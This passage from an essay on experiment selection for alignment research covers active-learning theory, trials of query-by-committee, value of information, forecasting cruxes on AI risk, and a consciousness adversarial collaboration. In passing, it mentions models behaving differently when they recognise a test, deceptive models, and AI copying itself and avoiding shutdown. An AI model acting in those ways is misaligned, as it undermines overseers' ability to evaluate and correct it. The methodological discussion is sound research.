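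One theory might predict that a training method causes misalignment in 45% of runs, and another might predict 55%. An experimenter needs about 270 runs to identify the correct theory 95% of the time. If no other experiment separates the two theories, choosing experiments better can't reduce this number.

Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, derived a general lower bound from this difficulty. For some problems, any method needs on the order of η² ÷ ε² experiments, where η is the error rate of the best available hypothesis and ε is the additional error that the experimenter will accept. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, strengthened the bound by a factor of d, the VC dimension.

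Halving ε then takes four times as many experiments, so progress is no longer exponential. Choosing experiments still saves some of them, however. The corresponding bound for random choice is d × η ÷ ε², which is larger by a factor of 1 ÷ η. Choosing could therefore reduce the number of experiments to about a tenth if the best hypothesis is wrong 10% of the time, and at best to about a quarter if it is wrong 25% of the time.

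In their proof, Beygelzimer and colleagues construct a problem in which most cases have an obvious answer and a few behave like slightly biased coins. The saving comes from skipping the obvious cases, which random choice keeps drawing, and tossing the coins instead. Even a perfect method has to toss each coin many times to learn which way it leans.

The bound matters only when ε is smaller than η. If the experimenter will accept an additional error as large as the noise, η² ÷ ε² is 1, and the bound allows fast progress. Early experiments can therefore narrow the field quickly even when later ones are slow. The error rate η also includes mistakes that arise because no hypothesis is right, which a later section covers.

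### Choosing one step at a time

The loop is greedy. At each step it picks the experiment with the highest expected gain, without planning ahead. Finding the best complete plan is usually infeasible, so it matters how much worse the greedy choices are than that plan.

When a batch is fixed in advance, choosing its experiments one at a time loses relatively little. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) shows that adding the most informative experiment at each step yields at least 63% of the information the best batch would provide, or 65% for a batch of ten. This requires that chance affects each run separately, so that experiments have diminishing returns, meaning that adding one to a larger batch never helps more than adding it to a smaller one.

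There is also a guarantee for experiments chosen one after another without noise. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, prove that greedy halving needs on average at most

(ln(1 ÷ p) + 1)²

times as many tests as the best plan, where p is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. Older proofs give a limit that grows with the logarithm itself rather than its square. For 64 equally likely theories the factor is about 27, so the guarantee rules out a disaster without promising efficiency. When tests that split the theories evenly are available at every step, greedy choice finds them and needs only six.

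Noise can break this guarantee, as Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, demonstrate. The following version of their example has 32 equally likely explanations for a model's behaviour. There is also an unknown quirk, equally likely to be present or absent, that reverses the results of some tests. The experimenter wants to know only the explanation and can run three types of experiment:

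- A *calibration test* shows whether the quirk is present.
- Five *splitting tests* each divide the explanations into halves, but their results are uninterpretable until the experimenter knows about the quirk.
- Thirty-two *single tests* each check one explanation and are unaffected by the quirk.

The best plan takes six tests: the calibration test, then the five splitting tests. On its own, neither the calibration test nor a splitting test gives any information about the explanation, so each has an expected gain of zero. Testing a single explanation has an expected gain of 0.20 bits, so the greedy rule checks the explanations one by one, which takes about 16 tests on average. With 512 explanations, the best plan takes ten tests and the greedy rule takes about 256.

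This could easily happen in alignment research. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. An experiment that measures this difference could let researchers interpret all the other results, even though it provides no evidence about the hypotheses in dispute.

The example also complicates the earlier advice to average the forecasts within each group of hypotheses so that the score ignores irrelevant differences. This averaging reduces the calibration test's gain to zero. Scoring the 64 combinations of explanation and quirk separately would have given the test a gain of one bit. But scoring every combination can fail too. In another example, one test answers the only question that matters, yet a rule that ignores the groups may run about half of all the tests before reaching it.

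Golovin and colleagues propose a different score. They pair each hypothesis with every hypothesis from a different group, weight the pairs by their probabilities, and choose the test expected to rule out at least one member of the largest weighted share of pairs. In the quirk example, the calibration test does this for 75% of the pairs, and a single test is expected to do it for 9%. Golovin and colleagues prove a guarantee for this rule similar to the one for greedy halving without noise.

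Looking two steps ahead would also work here. The calibration test and a splitting test together provide one bit about the explanation, compared with 0.40 bits for two single tests. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) describes a more general form of this planning, which accepts modest early gains when they lead to larger ones later. Comparing all pairs is practical for a short list, since 50 candidates make only 1,225 pairs.

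### A programme of ten or fifty experiments

Choosing which experiments to run can help a great deal even with a small budget. In the threshold example, ten chosen runs narrow the threshold to an interval of 0.1 percentage points, while ten random runs leave 17 points on average. Alignment researchers can vary many quantities this way, such as the amount of training data. The insecure-code effect was clear with 6,000 examples and very weak with 2,000, so 4,000 would be a natural next run. But the effect probably grows gradually, and estimating a curve from noisy rates takes more runs than finding a sharp threshold.

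Before starting, the experimenter can compare the information that the best affordable batch of experiments would jointly provide with the entropy of the hypotheses. If the hypotheses have six bits of entropy and the ten best experiments together provide one bit, even a perfect ranking of experiments will leave five bits unresolved. The money might be better spent on more informative measurements or on a narrower question. If the predictors are overconfident, this comparison will make the programme look more promising than it is.

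The counting bound can also create unrealistic expectations. Golovin and colleagues tested their rule on people by asking each person 30 questions to find which of four economic theories best described their choices, even though distinguishing four theories takes only 2 bits. An alignment lab with 30 training runs and noisy results should perhaps expect to separate a few broad explanations rather than 64 detailed ones.

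The theorem's stopping rule is harder to transfer to language models. For one threshold, with 1% error and 95% confidence, the procedure stops after seven experiments only if the committee then agrees on about 835 candidates in a row. Forecasts take little enough compute to make this practical. Such a long run of agreement would be strong evidence of accuracy for a committee drawn from a correct posterior, but much weaker evidence for language models with similar training.

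## What trials of the method have found

Researchers in genetics, chemistry, cognitive science and machine learning have compared choosing experiments by disagreement with choosing them at random. The results range from one chosen experiment being as informative as about ten random ones to random choice being more informative. Most of the trials are simulations, in which researchers know the truth and can check how close each method comes to it.

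### Choosing among explicit hypotheses

*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) described a robot that, like Adam, studied the functions of yeast genes. The researchers wrote a logical model of how yeast makes a group of amino acids, and the robot had to reconstruct parts of it by growing strains that each lacked a gene and testing which nutrients they needed. The robot's method of choosing experiments was competitive with human performance, and it cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

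The threefold saving over cheapest-first is a better guide to what an alignment laboratory might gain than the hundredfold saving over random choice. By these figures, random choice cost about 33 times as much as cheapest-first, which ignores what an experiment might reveal. Most of the hundredfold saving could therefore come from avoiding expensive experiments rather than from choosing informative ones, and a laboratory would presumably avoid needlessly expensive training runs anyway.

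The savings can be smaller still when there are few hypotheses. *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (2026) reports a simulation with eight candidate models of how four variables affect one another. The true model was always among the candidates, and the results had no noise. Choosing experiments by disagreement identified the true model after 1.50 experiments on average, compared with 2.24 for random choice. This saved about a third of the experiments, or 0.74 per problem.

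In *Active Learning in Symbolic Regression with Physical Constraints*, Medina, Gangan and colleagues (2023) used a program that searches for formulas that fit the data, and formed a committee from the formulas with the best trade-offs between accuracy and simplicity. In a test that started from three data points, choosing further points by the committee's disagreement recovered a known formula more often, and from fewer points, than choosing them at random.

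The team then added noise to the data for another formula. The program recovered the formula at a noise level of 0.01, but not at 0.1. The team didn't test random choice here, so it might have failed as well. The result suggests that noise can keep the right hypothesis from ever joining the committee, a problem that better ranking of experiments can't fix.

### Working out how an artificial agent learns

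The trial closest to alignment research is probably *ATLAS*, from a team at Google DeepMind, because its subject is an artificial agent. The experimenter sees only the agent's behaviour and tries to infer the algorithm behind it. In each experiment the agent repeatedly chooses between two options and sometimes receives a reward. The experimenter designs the schedule that sets which options will give a reward at each choice.

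The team tested two simulated agents. One used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each option's value and adjusts it after every reward. The other was a leaky actor-critic, which compares each reward with a running average and changes its preferences accordingly, while old preferences fade.

The loop begins with the results of two random schedules and repeats these steps:

1. Train neural networks of varying complexity on all the data so far.
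2. Pick two networks, usually ones that predict held-out data well.
3. Search for the schedule on which the two networks would behave most differently. The program starts from a random schedule and changes one payout at a time, keeping each change that increases the disagreement. It does this from 128 starting points.
4. Run the best schedule once on the real agent and add the result to the data.

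The team judged the chosen experiments by training new networks on the collected data and checking whether the best one had the same structure as the agent, meaning the same internal variables with the same connections. The table shows how many experiments each method needed to get the structure right in every run.

| Agent | Chosen by disagreement | Random payouts | Expert design |
|---|---|---|---|
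| Q-learning | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Leaky actor-critic | 100 | 1,000 | Never |

The expert design made the chance of a payout drift over time, as many laboratory studies do. Random choice came closer to choosing by disagreement on another measure, how well the network's internal states matched those of the Q-learning agent, but it still needed 500 experiments to equal 100 chosen by disagreement.

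The chosen experiments led to significantly better predictions of the agent's behaviour than random ones after 20 experiments for Q-learning, but only after 100 for the actor-critic. A laboratory that can do only ten training runs might see no benefit. The method also used a lot of computation to reduce the number of experiments needed, since each round took 30 to 60 minutes and eight parallel runs needed about a thousand machines or processes. That would be worthwhile if each experiment were a long training run.

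Language models can also design experiments that distinguish between theories. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes a system in which two language models propose decision-making experiments for which rival theories predict different results. When the researchers substituted random designs, the system recovered the true mechanism less well. But they also left out a test that rejects designs that fail to distinguish between the theories, so some of the benefit may have come from that test rather than from the language models' proposals.

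### Choosing which molecules to simulate

Chemists train neural networks to predict a molecule's energy because calculating it from quantum mechanics is slow. Smith, Nebgen and colleagues (2018), in *Less is more*, used five such networks and ran the slow calculation only for structures on which the networks' predictions varied by more than a set threshold.

They first checked whether disagreement was a sign of error. They had set the threshold to catch 98% of the large errors, and it flagged 58% of a set of randomly generated structures. The committee's average prediction had a typical error of 7.4 kilocalories per mole on the flagged structures and 1.5 on the rest. By their figures, about one in 80 of the unflagged structures still had a large error.

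With 10% as much data, the new networks performed as well as the team's earlier ones, which had learned from 22 million structures. With 25% as much data, their error was about a fifth of the earlier networks' error. However, Smith and colleagues compared the new dataset with their older one, not with a random selection from the same candidates. Error on several tests fell sharply when the team added amino acids, pairs of molecules and drug-like compounds, so some of the improvement came from a better list of candidates.

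The 10% figure is more informative because, up to that point, the new molecules came from the same database as the old ones. But the project started from a pruned version of the old dataset, and the pruning was based on known errors instead of disagreement. The trial is good evidence for the whole procedure, but it can't show how much of the saving comes from the committee.

These were also unusually good conditions for the method. The calculation gives the same answer each time, the networks are flexible enough to fit it closely, and the team could add tens of thousands of structures per round. An alignment laboratory will have far fewer results that could reveal errors in its committee's predictions.

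### Simulated scientists who did better at random

Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman (2021), in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, simulated groups of scientists who collect observations, form theories and share what they find. Each simulated world has 20 or 100 measurable properties, and its observations fall into 2, 10 or 30 clusters. A theory is a small neural network that has to compress an observation into three or six numbers and then reconstruct it.

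The scientists choose their next observation in one of several ways. Those who seek disagreement collect an observation near an earlier one on which their theory and a colleague's differ. Others collect observations near those their theory explains well (confirmation) or badly (falsification), or as far as possible from anything they have seen (novelty). The table shows average errors relative to scientists who chose at random, from 9,060 simulations. Negative numbers mean smaller errors.

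| Strategy | Error on own data | Error on the whole world |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +158 | +262 |
| Falsification | −276 | +657 |
| Disagreement | −405 | +667 |
| Confirmation | −433 | +1,228 |

Scientists who pursued disagreement were better than the random group at explaining their own data but worse at explaining the world. Their observations were less varied and easier to fit, so they would have had little reason to doubt their method. Training the theories on up to 100 random observations beforehand didn't change the ranking.

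This is a serious warning, but the simulated strategy differs from the loop that alignment researchers would use. Except for the 10% of choices that are random, it returns to somewhere near a previous observation, rather than searching a list of untried experiments for the one with the highest disagreement. Dubova and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms with a proven record in active learning rarely resemble the strategies they tested. The simulated theories also couldn't have been right, because a handful of numbers can't describe worlds that complex. And the researchers measured success on random draws from the whole world, the same kind of data the random group had trained on.

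Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023) tested the claim in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, using well-known models of human cognition as the ground truth. The simulated researcher fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula for the probability of a response. The committee consisted of two versions of this formula, one that allowed the experimental variables to interact and one that didn't. Each of the 50 rounds added the ten conditions that scored highest under the strategy being tested.

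Choosing by disagreement did worse than random choice on all four cognitive tasks. The error was about 39% higher for categorising objects and 37% higher for switching between tasks, but only 4% and 1% higher for the other two. In task switching, the error grew as data accumulated. Another strategy, which trained a network to predict where the formula would fail, did better than random choice on one task and worse on three.

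Musslick and colleagues blame narrow sampling. The responses collected by the disagreement rule had 71% to 92% less variance than those collected at random. This explanation seems plausible, but one correlation they offer in support is hard to interpret. They report a correlation of 0.51 between error and variance across all the runs, so more varied data went with larger errors. The tasks with the most variable responses also had the largest errors, so the correlation probably reflects differences between tasks.

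Another weakness in the design could account for much of the failure. The procedure never reduces the weight of the simpler formula, however badly it fits. Under Bayes' rule, that formula would soon lose its weight if interactions clearly mattered, and the experiments would stop testing whether they do. Instead, the procedure kept selecting the conditions on which the two formulas differed most. The trial therefore shows what can happen when an experimenter scores disagreement without reweighting the formulas.

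The same trial included a rule that needs only one model and picks the conditions where that model's predictions are least certain. This rule did about as well as random choice on three tasks and worse on one, which was still better than the committee overall. Ding and colleagues report the opposite from experience in physics, where query by committee usually gives more accurate results than uncertainty alone when examples are limited. The trial's committee of two crude formulas may have been too poor to show that advantage.

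Choosing experiments at random also takes more preparation than it may seem to. *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022), a commentary on the work by Dubova's team, describes a hypothetical researcher who studies charts by picking chart types, tasks and data at random. Someone still has to decide which options to include, just as someone had to think of the insecure-code dataset.

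Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman published their study in a journal in February 2026 with a new subtitle, a question about whether random choice can lead to better theories. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method*, Dubova thinks it is too early for scientists to replace carefully designed experiments with random ones.

### Asking people which answer is better

Alignment researchers have used committee disagreement to choose which questions to ask people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's judgements of which of two short clips showed better behaviour. Several networks predicted each judgement, and people saw the pairs on which the predictions varied most. On some tasks, this rule led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random.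 The team described the rule as a crude approximation and suggested that the expected value of the information would be a better guide.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested the method with a committee of reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two texts a person will prefer. Choosing pairs of texts by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random, and disagreement was only weakly related to the committee's errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because all had started from the same language model, which is the problem with committees of copies described earlier.

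Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*. Selecting by uncertainty alone tends to produce redundant examples, so they combined a measure of the model's uncertainty with a preference for varied prompts. On two datasets, their method needed 33% and 68% fewer human judgements than random choice. Enforcing variety may be a simple way to avoid the narrow sampling seen in the cognitive simulations.

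All three studies used the method to choose training data for a reward model. A single comparison takes a person seconds or minutes, so choosing a poor one wastes little time, whereas a poorly chosen alignment experiment can waste days of computing.

### When a different model uses the data

A dataset usually outlasts the model that selected it. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) trained new models on data that an earlier model had selected. The new models did not consistently do better than models trained on a random sample. The benefits for the original model also varied by task, and a team can't easily find out in advance whether its task will benefit, because comparing strategies means collecting the data several times.

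This probably happens because a model selects examples that reduce its own uncertainty, and its successor is uncertain about different ones. This matters for alignment laboratories because they replace their models often. The committee that forecasts results will soon include newer models, and researchers will want to know whether results from this year's AI systems hold for next year's.

*ATLAS* tested the first problem, with encouraging results. The team used ordinary recurrent networks to choose the experiments, then trained more structured networks on the resulting data. The structured networks predicted behaviour slightly worse than when trained on data they had chosen themselves, but otherwise did about as well. With eight runs per condition, the test could have missed a moderate difference. It also used the same experimental subject throughout, so it can't show whether conclusions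 about one agent carry over to another.

These findings may differ because the experiments had different purposes. Lowell and colleagues measured predictive performance, which depends on having examples from everywhere the model must make predictions. The DeepMind team wanted to identify a mechanism. If two kinds of network are used to identify the same mechanism, an experiment that exposes it will probably help either.

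### What separates the successes from the failures

The following table compares six trials on whether the committee could have contained the truth and on how noisy the results were.

| Trial | Could a member be right? | Noise | Disagreement compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | Yes | Real laboratory results | 99% lower cost |
| *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* | Yes | None | 33% fewer experiments |
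| *ATLAS* | Very nearly | Considerable | 80% to 90% fewer experiments |
| Smith and colleagues | Very nearly | None | 90% less data, against an older dataset |
| Musslick and colleagues | No | Slight | 1% to 39% larger error |
| Dubova and colleagues | No | Considerable | Larger error |

The quality of the hypotheses separates the successful trials from the failures much better than noise does. The agents in the DeepMind study acted partly at random, so the same schedule could produce different behaviour each time, but the experiments the method chose still did far better than random ones. The score allows for chance variation because it compares the probability each network assigns to its own simulated behaviour with the probability it assigns to the other's. The four cognitive models had very little noise, but the method failed on all of them. Six trials from different fields can't establish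 that hypothesis quality matters more than noise, particularly since the failures also used weaker versions of the method. They do suggest that an alignment laboratory should work on better hypotheses before refining the ranking.

Including the right hypothesis in the committee may not be enough if its members also disagree about many other things. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026) compares disagreement with random choice and with a method called CARTOGRAPH in simulated drug studies that aim to identify how a drug moves through the body. In one case, CARTOGRAPH needed one round, disagreement two and random choice four. In most of the others, disagreement did as well as CARTOGRAPH.

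The paper also varies the number of dimensions in a problem while leaving only one unresolved. The share of effort that disagreement directed to the unresolved dimension fell from about half with two dimensions to about 17% with fifteen. Language models that forecast alignment experiments may likewise disagree about learning rates, dataset quality and much else. An experimenter who cares only about whether *content* or *intent* is right should group the forecasts by that question before scoring, as described earlier.

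The best way to choose experiments also depends on what the data is for. Both sets of cognitive simulations scored a theory by its average error over every possible condition, which favours random sampling. An experimenter who wants to know how often fine-tuning causes misalignment across many models and datasets should probably include a large random sample. Someone who wants to know why insecure code causes misalignment has more reason to choose experiments by disagreement.

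None of these trials tested the method on choosing alignment experiments. The preference studies come from alignment research, but they used the method to choose questions for people to answer. The DeepMind study examined very simple agents that can't recognise a test or hide what they have learned.

A laboratory could run a first trial without any new training runs. It could hide the known answers in the *Alignment Forecasting* benchmark, let a committee choose 50 of them to reveal, one at a time, and measure how well the committee then predicts the rest. Repeating this with 50 answers chosen at random would give the baseline that Smith and colleagues lacked. Training a new kind of predictor on each set would show whether the committee's choices are also useful for predictors outside it. The trial would cover only experiments that somebody had already thought of, so it couldn't test whether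 the method would have found something as unexpected as emergent misalignment.

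## Choosing experiments that could change a decision

Researchers can learn a great deal from an experiment without it changing what anybody does. Expected information gain measures only how much a result is expected to narrow down the hypotheses. A lab deciding whether to use a training method also needs to know whether the result could change its choice.

### Calculating the value of information

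The value of information is how much better we expect a decision to turn out if we know an experiment's result first:

value of information = expected payoff of deciding after the result − expected payoff of deciding now.

Suppose a laboratory has a new method for training away deception, with a 0.6 probability of working. If it works, using it is worth 10 units, which could be millions of dollars or some rougher measure of benefit. If it fails, the model goes on deceiving people, for a loss of 20 units. Not using the method is worth zero. The laboratory can run a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the method works.

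Using the method untested has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so without the test the laboratory would not use the method. With the test, it can use the method only if the method passes. The chance that the method works and passes is 0.54, and the chance that it doesn't work but passes is 0.04, so the expected payoff is 0.54 × 10 − 0.04 × 20 = 4.6. The test is therefore worth 4.6 units, and the laboratory should run it if it costs less than that.

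Now suppose that the loss from failure is only 1 unit. Using the method untested has an expected payoff of 5.6. If the method fails the test, it still has a 14% chance of working, and using it has an expected payoff of about 0.6. The laboratory would use the method after either result, so the test is worth nothing.

The expected information gain is the same in both cases. The test has a 58% chance of a pass, which has an entropy of 0.981 bits, and 0.469 bits of that is noise. The remaining 0.51 bits don't depend on the cost of failure, but the value of the test does:

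| Cost of failure | Choice without the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use the method | 0 |
| 5 | Use the method | 1.2 |
| 15 | Either | 4.8 |
| 20 | Do without | 4.6 |
| 100 | Do without | 1.4 |
| 150 | Do without | 0 |

The test is worth most when the two options are evenly balanced. It is worthless again when a failure would lose 150 units, because a method that has passed still has a 7% chance of failing, which is too high to justify using it. This matters for alignment, where some failures would be catastrophic. A 99% accurate test would be worth 5.3 units with the same potential loss, so a laboratory facing such a decision may do better to improve one test than to run several different ones.

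### Three ways to rank experiments

Experimenters can also rank candidates by predicted payoff and try whatever they expect to work best, as Wang and colleagues did with their world-model forecasts. This can lead to a different choice from either information gain or value of information. Suppose that a laboratory can afford one of the following experiments:

- *Explanation*: a test that tells two equally likely explanations of emergent misalignment apart with 95% accuracy. The laboratory will remove insecure code from its training data either way.
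- *Risky method*: the 90% accurate test described above, with a failure cost of 20.
- *Small change*: a 90% accurate test of a minor adjustment to training. The adjustment has a 95% chance of helping, is worth 7 units if it does and costs 1 if it doesn't.

| Experiment | Expected information gain (bits) | Value of information | Predicted payoff of what it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
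| Risky method | 0.51 | 4.6 | −2 |
| Small change | 0.12 | 0 | 6.6 |

Each rule picks a different experiment. When researchers score proposals, as they did for TASTE, they probably mix all three considerations.

A laboratory that chooses experiments by predicted payoff would test the small change. It should simply adopt that change without a test, since it would adopt it even if the test failed. Choosing by predicted payoff makes more sense when the run itself produces the benefit, for example when AI agents search for the method with the highest score. Even then, the average payoff can understate the value of trying a change that can be discarded if it fails. A change that is equally likely to gain or lose 20 units has a predicted payoff of zero, but trying it and keeping it only if it helps gains 10 units on average.

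Value of information suits decisions with known options, such as whether to release a model or which of two training methods to use. Calculating it requires an estimate of the loss from failure. People may dispute that estimate, but a rough one is often enough. In the first example, the test has positive value whenever the loss from failure is between about 1.7 and 135 units.

The rule can undervalue experiments in two ways. First, scoring tests one at a time can miss their combined value. When failure means a loss of 1 unit, one test has no value, but two tests with independent errors have a combined value of 0.26, because the laboratory would change its decision if both failed. Second, the rule assigns no value to an experiment for informing a decision nobody has thought of yet. For example, the insecure-code experiment would have scored close to zero while it was in the backlog.

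Information gain is therefore a better guide early on, when a result may affect many later decisions. Once the laboratory has a particular decision to make, the experimenter can go through the highest-scoring experiments and ask what the laboratory would do after each possible result. If the answer is always the same, the experiment needs some other justification.

### Cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would shift the views of people in a dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the Forecasting Research Institute's search for cruxes in April and May 2023. The participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were concerned domain experts and eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (people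 with an outstanding record of accurate forecasts).

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read and debated, and they proposed questions, most of which would have an answer by 2030. For each question, they estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the risk of catastrophe if it was. The researchers used these estimates to calculate the risk if the answer was no.

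The debate did little to change either group's views. The sceptics' median risk estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, partly for reasons unrelated to the project. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of their disagreement.

The institute scores each question by what it calls "value of information", but the formula measures only expected information gain about whether the catastrophe will happen, not whether the answer would change a decision. One sceptic thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. For that person, a question that moved the forecast from 1% to 25% would have no value for choosing a policy.

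By this measure, the best question for the median concerned participant would remove about 5% of their uncertainty, and the best question for the median sceptic would remove about 10%. The groups' most informative questions were largely different, but each group would learn most from finding out whether people it trusted had changed their minds. Six questions, including whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment, were uninformative for the median member of either group.

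A second measure, value of discrimination, compares two people's current disagreement with the disagreement they should expect after learning the answer to a question. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of two invented people who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes transformative economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but they put the chance of such growth at 1% and 44%. Once they learn whether the growth happened, they will agree almost completely.

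This works because the two people forecast different answers. Nobody can expect their own risk estimate to rise or fall on average, because the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out. If both people gave the growth the same probability, the expected gap between their risk estimates, in percentage points, could not shrink. A good crux, like a high disagreement score, therefore requires different forecasts of the result. It also requires the parties to agree roughly on what each result would mean.

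If that second condition isn't met, an answer can increase disagreement. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. The median concerned participant would go down to 6% after a yes and up to 32% after a no, while the median sceptic would stay at 0.1% either way. The concerned group gave a yes only a 20% chance and the sceptics 3%, so the likely answer was a no, which would widen the gap.

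The strongest crux that could bring the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the pair of participants with the median score, learning the answer would reduce the expected gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or roughly 5%. A yes would widen this pair's gap to about 30 points, because the concerned member would become much more worried while the sceptic's view would barely change. The expected reduction comes from a no, which is more likely and would narrow the gap to about 19 points.

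The more likely explanation seems to be that real disagreements about AI risk rest on many questions, most of which will still be open in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* offers a different explanation, that the parties would already disagree less if one question could remove most of a large disagreement. But the invented pair are 39 points apart, and a single question would settle their dispute. The study didn't measure how participants would respond to several answers at once, so a set of questions might do much better than the 5% suggests.

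### Conditional trees

The institute has also tested a way of finding better questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) began by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date such as 2030 and would greatly raise the estimate. The interviewer recorded the new estimate and asked for another event at a later date, given that the first had happened. The resulting chain of events and estimates is a conditional tree.

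McCaslin and colleagues turned the interviews into 75 precisely worded questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much each answer would change their own view. The team then compared 13 of the questions with ten popular ones from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The most informative question overall, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response, would remove 6.3% of the forecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

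The comparison somewhat favors the method, because people on forecasting websites don't choose questions for what the answers would reveal about extinction. Eight forecasters is also a very small sample, and the process took a lot of work. Still, the interviews would be easy to adapt to alignment experiments. Researchers could start from a claim that matters sooner, such as that a training method will still work on next year's models, and ask experts which results would change their minds. The interviewers noticed that people tended to propose dramatic but improbable events, which are rarely informative on average, so researchers would need to watch for this.

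The essay *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests another use for such trees. One person can reuse the questions in another person's model and assign their own probabilities. Two alignment researchers could do this to see whether they disagree about what an experiment will find or about what the finding would mean.

### A contest between two theories of consciousness

Rival researchers can also design an experiment together. The Cogitate consortium did this for two theories of consciousness, and *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's intrinsic ability to influence itself, and is found mainly towards the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace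 theory (GNWT), consciousness arises when the brain broadcasts information widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, is central to this.

Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory agreed with neutral researchers on three contrasting predictions, what would count as passing or failing, and how to interpret each outcome. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published this plan before the results, in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions...* (2023). The neutral researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with MRI scanners, magnetic sensors or, in 34 patients, electrodes inside the skull.

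| Question | IIT predicted | GNWT predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | At the back, with nothing added by prefrontal data | In the prefrontal cortex too | The type of picture in both areas, but its orientation almost only at the back; prefrontal data added nothing |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture is in view | Short prefrontal bursts when the picture appears and disappears | Some lasting activity at the back; a prefrontal burst at the start but not at the end |
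| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the experience lasts | The prefrontal cortex and specialised visual areas, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back; a brief prefrontal link on one of two measures |

The results challenged parts of both theories. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the consortium declined to give a verdict, and GNWT's supporters published their own interpretation of the data. IIT's supporters emphasised the lasting activity at the back of the brain and argued that consciousness doesn't require the prefrontal cortex. GNWT's supporters emphasised the prefrontal burst, which carried information about the picture even when the picture was irrelevant to the viewer's task.

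The rules agreed beforehand limited how freely each side could interpret the results. A theory passed the first test only if activity in the brain area it predicted revealed both the type of picture and its orientation. Without that rule, GNWT's supporters could have claimed success because prefrontal activity distinguished faces from objects. The plan also stated how much each prediction mattered. It treated the first as non-critical for IIT, which concerns information available to the network itself rather than to an outside observer, so IIT's supporters couldn't count success on it as a major victory.

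The synchrony test shows why the plan should name the measure as well. The consortium's preregistered measure supported neither theory. Because that measure is sensitive to noise, the researchers then tried another, which showed the brief prefrontal link that GNWT had predicted. Readers know which measure was registered, so they can give the second result less weight.

Researchers can agree on what counts as a failed prediction and still disagree about how much the failure should count against a theory. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* describes the three predictions as quite peripheral because each relies on many additional assumptions about the brain. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theory's supporters could change their view of where consciousness is located and keep the rest of the theory.

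### Fixing the reading of a result

The same thing could happen in alignment research. In the earlier example, *content* fell from 0.6 to 0.25 because the actual result, no misalignment after training on openly requested insecure code, had only a 20% chance under that hypothesis. Suppose a supporter of *content* then argues that the model could tell a teaching exercise from real work, so the chance of seeing no misalignment was really 80%. With this figure, *content* falls only to 0.57 and remains the favourite.

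The supporter may be right about the model. But if they had given the revised figure before the run, the experiment's expected information gain would have been 0.01 bits instead of 0.38, and the laboratory would probably have run a different experiment.

Before an alignment experiment, each party should therefore write down the main measure, the probability of each result under each hypothesis, and what the laboratory will do after each result. Probabilities are more useful than a pass mark because Bayes' rule can turn them directly into new weights on the hypotheses. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a later contest between theories of consciousness that takes this approach, registering each theory's predictions and then comparing the theories by Bayesian methods.

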